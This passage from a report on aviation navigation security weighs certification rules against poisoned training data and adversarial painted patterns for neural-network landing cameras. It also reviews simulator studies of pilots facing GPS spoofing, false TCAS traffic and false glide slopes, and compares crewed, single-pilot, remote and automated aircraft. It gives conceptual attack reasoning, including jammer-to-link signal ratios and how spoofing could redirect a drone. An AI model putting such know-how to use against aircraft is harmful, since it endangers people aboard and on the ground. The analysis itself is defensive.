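The case for keeping the present rules is that their process doesn't depend on any particular technology. Engineers assess what an attacker could reach, how bad the result would be and how hard the attack is, and they can do this for a neural network as well as for a data link. Under CS 25.1319, the manufacturer chooses the protections. Guidance could name training data as an asset and deceptive patterns as a threat scenario. Authorities can amend guidance much faster than rules; the FAA's security rule, for example, was still unfinished ten years after experts recommended it.

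Existing safety methods can also limit the damage. If an independent sensor reliably detects a false camera-based position before the aircraft is in danger, the network's vulnerability to adversarial patterns matters less.

The case for new objectives starts with the present rules' focus on preventing unauthorised access. American special conditions require systems to be isolated from such access or protected against it. But a manufacturer can't isolate a landing camera from the scene in front of it, and access controls such as locked network ports don't remove a weakness in how a neural network interprets images. Guidance also can't easily extend a rule to painted patterns when the rule's definition covers only electronic interactions.

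New objectives could require manufacturers to trace the origin of all training data, test the network against attackers who know how it works, and state the largest adversarial pattern the system can tolerate. Stating that limit would help airports know what to look for. But researchers don't yet know enough to set a sound pass mark. If authorities set one too early, manufacturers might design networks that withstand the tested attacks but remain vulnerable to others.

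Added guidance is probably enough for poisoned data, because Part-IS and the ED-202A process already cover the people, computers and files involved. Painted patterns require at least a change in the rules' scope, so that manufacturers can't exclude them merely because paint isn't electronic. Until researchers can justify a pass mark for the network itself, authorities could limit approval of landing cameras to approaches where an independent source can reveal a false position in time. That would rule out some of the approaches where a camera would be most useful, namely those with neither GNSS nor an ILS.

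## Whether aircraft without pilots are easier to deceive

On today's airliners, the pilots are one of the independent checks against a false position. They can look out of the window, notice that the clock is wrong, ask a controller for headings, and stop using an instrument they no longer trust. An aircraft with fewer pilots, or none, needs another way to detect a false position and respond to it.

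### The case for pilots

Engineers design automatic checks for the failures they foresee, but a pilot can use any clue, including one that nobody intended as a navigation check. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper that the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) sent to ICAO in August 2025, describes the second pilot as "a critical layer of monitoring, cross-checking and operating redundancy". The federations argue that two people with a shared picture of the flight can adapt when circumstances change, and that relying on automation instead would add new risks, such as programming errors. Franklin also says that coping with degraded navigation depends partly on good teamwork in the cockpit.

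EASA commissioned research on two proposals for smaller crews. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot would fly the whole flight alone. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) wrote in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that the hardest failures to detect are those that produce wrong data without a warning, such as GPS spoofing. Detection then depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness.

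In the simulator tests, pilots in 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. The researchers found no adequate substitute for one pilot checking another, and concluded that nobody could currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two.

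EASA then paused its research on single-pilot operations, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reported that the agency had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA wants cockpits to have several new systems, including one for awareness of security threats, before it reconsiders.

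The tests are good evidence that two pilots are safer than one in today's cockpits. They are weaker evidence about spoofing, which they did not include, and about future automation, because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their systems. Both sides also have money at stake. ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) accuses the industry of removing a safety net for profit, but pilots' unions have jobs to protect.

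### The case for software

Software can compare every sensor many times a second for the whole flight without getting tired or startled. It can also use the sensors' measurements directly, so a false map on a display need not mislead it. A crew has to notice a problem, agree on the cause and change the settings. IFALPA's *GNSS interference, Pilots Perspective* (2024) warns that crews must deselect GNSS before they enter a spoofed area, or very soon afterwards. Software could deselect it within seconds.

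The fatigue results also support this case, because exhausted pilots monitor poorly. European pilots who answered a survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague, including severe fatigue, about twice per 1,000 flight hours. EASA gave possible safety gains as one reason for the research.

Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (2025) that an airliner with one pilot would have to fly and land itself if that pilot collapsed. Its designers would therefore need to build most of the automation that a pilotless aircraft needs. Some small aircraft already have an automatic emergency landing system. Manufacturers are developing protection against jamming and spoofing, but they keep the details secret, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

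Continuous checking increases the number of false alarms. Software that compares two positions ten times a second makes 36,000 comparisons an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the software will raise one about every 28 hours on average. Designers can require a disagreement to last for a while before the software acts, but that delays the response to a real attack.

### Airline pilots under attack

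In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested 30 pilots who were currently or recently qualified on the Airbus A320. The simulator ran X-Plane 11 on two gaming computers with generic controls. Each pilot flew alone, while a researcher pressed buttons on request and passed on messages from air traffic control. After a practice flight, the pilots each made three flights of about half an hour, with a different attack in each.

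| System attacked | What happened | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | False "pull up" alarm at about 500 feet on approach | 20 broke off the approach; 10 landed | 12 switched the system off and landed; 8 landed with it on |
| TCAS | Up to ten false aircraft during the flight | 29 followed the instructions to climb or descend | 26 reduced the alerts, including 11 who switched TCAS off |
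| ILS glide slope | False descent path leading about 2 km too far along the runway | 26 broke off the approach; 4 landed by sight | All 26 landed on a later approach |

Smith and colleagues did not publish separate detection rates. Two of the attacks set off alarms that pilots could hardly miss, so the difficulty was working out that they were false. Seven of the ten pilots who landed straight away despite the terrain warning had recognised it as false, and most pilots eventually realised the TCAS traffic wasn't real.

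The false glide slope did not set off any alarms. Every pilot noticed something wrong, but those who broke off the approach did so at an average of 930 feet, only 1.1 miles from touchdown. Many noticed only when they saw the runway-side lights that show the correct descent angle. In thick fog they might not have seen those lights in time. Several pilots said that a false path ending short of the runway would have been much more dangerous.

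The TCAS attack caused the most trouble. Pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 false instructions before reducing the alerts. Six made extra manoeuvres to avoid the false traffic, and some turned back to the departure airport (two in the results table, four in the discussion). Switching TCAS off was an understandable way to end the distraction, but it removed protection against real aircraft. However, the simulated attacker was very capable. With the 4.2 km range that Longo and colleagues later achieved in the laboratory, producing ten false aircraft on one flight would require transmitters at many points along the route.

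None of the pilots had a major incident, which supports the case for pilots. But after the glide-slope attack, nine of the 26 who tried again to land chose a satellite-based approach, which GPS jamming would have made unavailable.

The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, so they were probably more suspicious than usual. But they had no second pilot to help, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the simulator. Smith and colleagues concluded that it is "unrealistic to rely on humans to plug the gap between safety and security". They also cite an earlier experiment in which crews noticed most attacks on their navigation equipment but missed some.

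### Student pilots and false GPS data

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna 172. Seven were beginners without a licence, 14 had a private licence or instrument rating, and nine had a commercial licence or were instructors. Each flew three scenarios:

- On a flight from Naples to Fort Myers in Florida, false distances, times and courses led towards the wrong airport.
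- On approach to Tampa in poor visibility, a false course led towards the wrong parallel runway while the airspeed reading rose.
- After take-off from Daytona Beach, the airspeed reading fell to 60 knots and then to zero.

The pilots took an average of 47 seconds to respond, during which an aircraft flying at 110 knots covers 2.6 km. Beginners took 52 seconds and the most experienced group took 42. Durieux and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but the study had 30 pilots in three groups, and the threshold they give fits a test on six values in two groups.

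The researchers classed each flight as a success, a failure or dangerous, for example if the pilot risked a stall. More experienced pilots did better, but the paper doesn't give the number of flights in each class or a detection rate. The pilots all seemed to assume at first that an instrument or radio had failed. Experienced pilots were more likely to radio for help when they were unsure.

Only the first scenario is purely a test of false navigation data. The third is closer to an instrument failure, because a Cessna measures airspeed from air pressure, not GPS, and the second is a mixture of the two. The simulator couldn't falsify the moving map, so a pilot who looked at it could see the aircraft's true position. In other ways the test was harder than a real flight, because there were no warnings and no controller to notice the aircraft going off course. The test shows that inexperienced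 pilots can misdiagnose false data, but it is weak evidence about how airline crews respond to spoofing.

### Independent information

In both experiments, pilots did best when they had a source that the attack had not affected, such as the runway lights or the moving map. Suppose each pilot misses a false position 30% of the time. Two pilots who check different sources and make unrelated mistakes will both miss it 9% of the time, but if they look at the same false map, the figure could stay close to 30%. Over an ocean at night, with no radar coverage and nothing to see outside, a second pilot may therefore add little protection unless the aircraft has an independent inertial position.

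The same applies to software. Comparing GPS with a hybrid inertial position a hundred times a second achieves little if false GPS data has already made that position wrong. An automated aircraft needs sensors that don't share a weakness, and rules for which one to trust when they disagree.

Pilots can also talk to a controller who sees the aircraft on radar, a source of information that is hard to give to software. A controller could send headings to an automated aircraft by text, but an attacker might forge those messages too.

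False traffic is a problem for aircraft with and without pilots. Rutten and colleagues assume that airliners approved for eMCO would follow TCAS instructions automatically. An attacker could then move the aircraft with every false alert, whereas the pilots in the simulator eventually stopped obeying. Designers could program the software to ignore repeated alerts, but an attacker could exploit that rule to make it ignore an alert about a real aircraft.

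### When the control link is jammed too

A remote pilot cannot look out of a cockpit window and normally sees the position the aircraft reports. If the aircraft accepts a spoofed position, the pilot sees the same false position unless radar or another source on the ground shows the true one.

Help from the ground also has to reach the aircraft. GNSS jamming doesn't automatically block the control link, which uses other frequencies, but an attacker can jam both. The link may itself depend on GNSS if it needs accurate time, or needs the aircraft's position to point an antenna at a satellite. If the jammer and the remote pilot's transmitter have equal power and similar antennas, the ratio of their signals at the aircraft is

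jamming / control = (d/j)²

where d is the distance to the remote pilot's transmitter and j is the distance to the jammer. If a drone is 2 km from its pilot and 500 metres from the jammer, the jamming is 16 times stronger. Some links can tolerate that, but the jammer's advantage grows as the drone approaches it.

When the link to the remote pilot fails, the aircraft has to follow instructions stored on board. If those instructions tell it to fly home using GNSS, a spoofer can lead it to a different place, as Iran claimed to have done with the American drone it captured in 2011. The stored instructions therefore have to work even when the link and GNSS fail together.

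In their single-pilot study, Rutten and colleagues name the security and reliability of the air-ground link as a main obstacle to replacing the second pilot with someone on the ground. In one version of the plan, a ground operator supervises several flights and helps whichever one needs it. If an operator has five flights and each needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, two or more will need help at once about 0.1% of the time. But if all five fly through the same jamming, they may all need help at once.

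### Airliners, cargo aircraft and small drones

When one pilot of an airliner is asleep, the other still has the windows, the instruments and contact with controllers, but loses the second pilot's checks. Those checks may not return as soon as the second pilot wakes, because a person can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. At 450 knots the aircraft covers about 260 nautical miles in that time. Airlines could keep both pilots awake through known spoofing areas, so the greater risk is unexpected interference. The North Sea disruption of 9 November 2026, described earlier, lasted 19 minutes according to the flight-data company HEXBIRD, so a pilot woken when it began might still have been impaired when it ended.

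A remotely supervised cargo aircraft could be large enough to carry the same inertial systems, DME and ILS receivers as an airliner, so its backup navigation could be as good. If the control link fails, though, there is no one on board to look outside or answer a controller. Controllers could still keep other traffic away if they knew the aircraft's route in advance. Removing the pilots reduces the number of people at risk on board, but not the risk to people on the ground or in other aircraft.

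Small drones have the weakest backup navigation. If a cheap accelerometer has a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.05 × t² metres, which is 90 metres after one minute and 9 km after ten. Errors in the drone's estimated tilt would add to this. An airliner's inertial system drifting 2 nautical miles an hour would be off by about 600 metres after ten minutes. Unlike an airliner, however, a drone can often land straight away. A pilot who can see the drone also has independent information, as the safety pilot did in the 2012 White Sands test. A small drone flying beyond its pilot's sight is probably the easiest of these aircraft to deceive.

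### What a fair test would measure

No published trial seems to have exposed pilots and automation to the same navigation attacks. EASA's simulator tests, which came closest to comparing crews, found no difference in how crews handled an engine fire after one pilot had flown alone while the other rested. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

A fair trial would give two pilots, one pilot, a remote pilot and an automated system the same aircraft, sensors and attacks. It would include ordinary failures and flights without an attack, to show how often each group rejects a good signal. Some runs would also jam the control link. The trial would need to measure:

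- how many attacks each group detects, and how many false alarms it raises
- how far the aircraft strays before anyone or anything corrects it
- whether the group then chooses a reliable source
- whether the flight ends safely, without endangering other aircraft

Testing 30 pilots is not enough to show whether aircraft without pilots are easier to deceive. Even if all 30 cope with an attack, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 95% success rate and a 90% one would require about 430 flights in each group. Researchers can run automated systems through thousands of simulated flights much more cheaply, but those flights include only the attacks the researchers thought of. A separate team that fully understands how the software works should therefore design the attacks.

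The trial should also include pilots with software that compares the sensors and explains any disagreement. Airlines could use such software without removing anyone from the cockpit, and it would address the main difficulty in both simulator studies, which was working out what had gone wrong.
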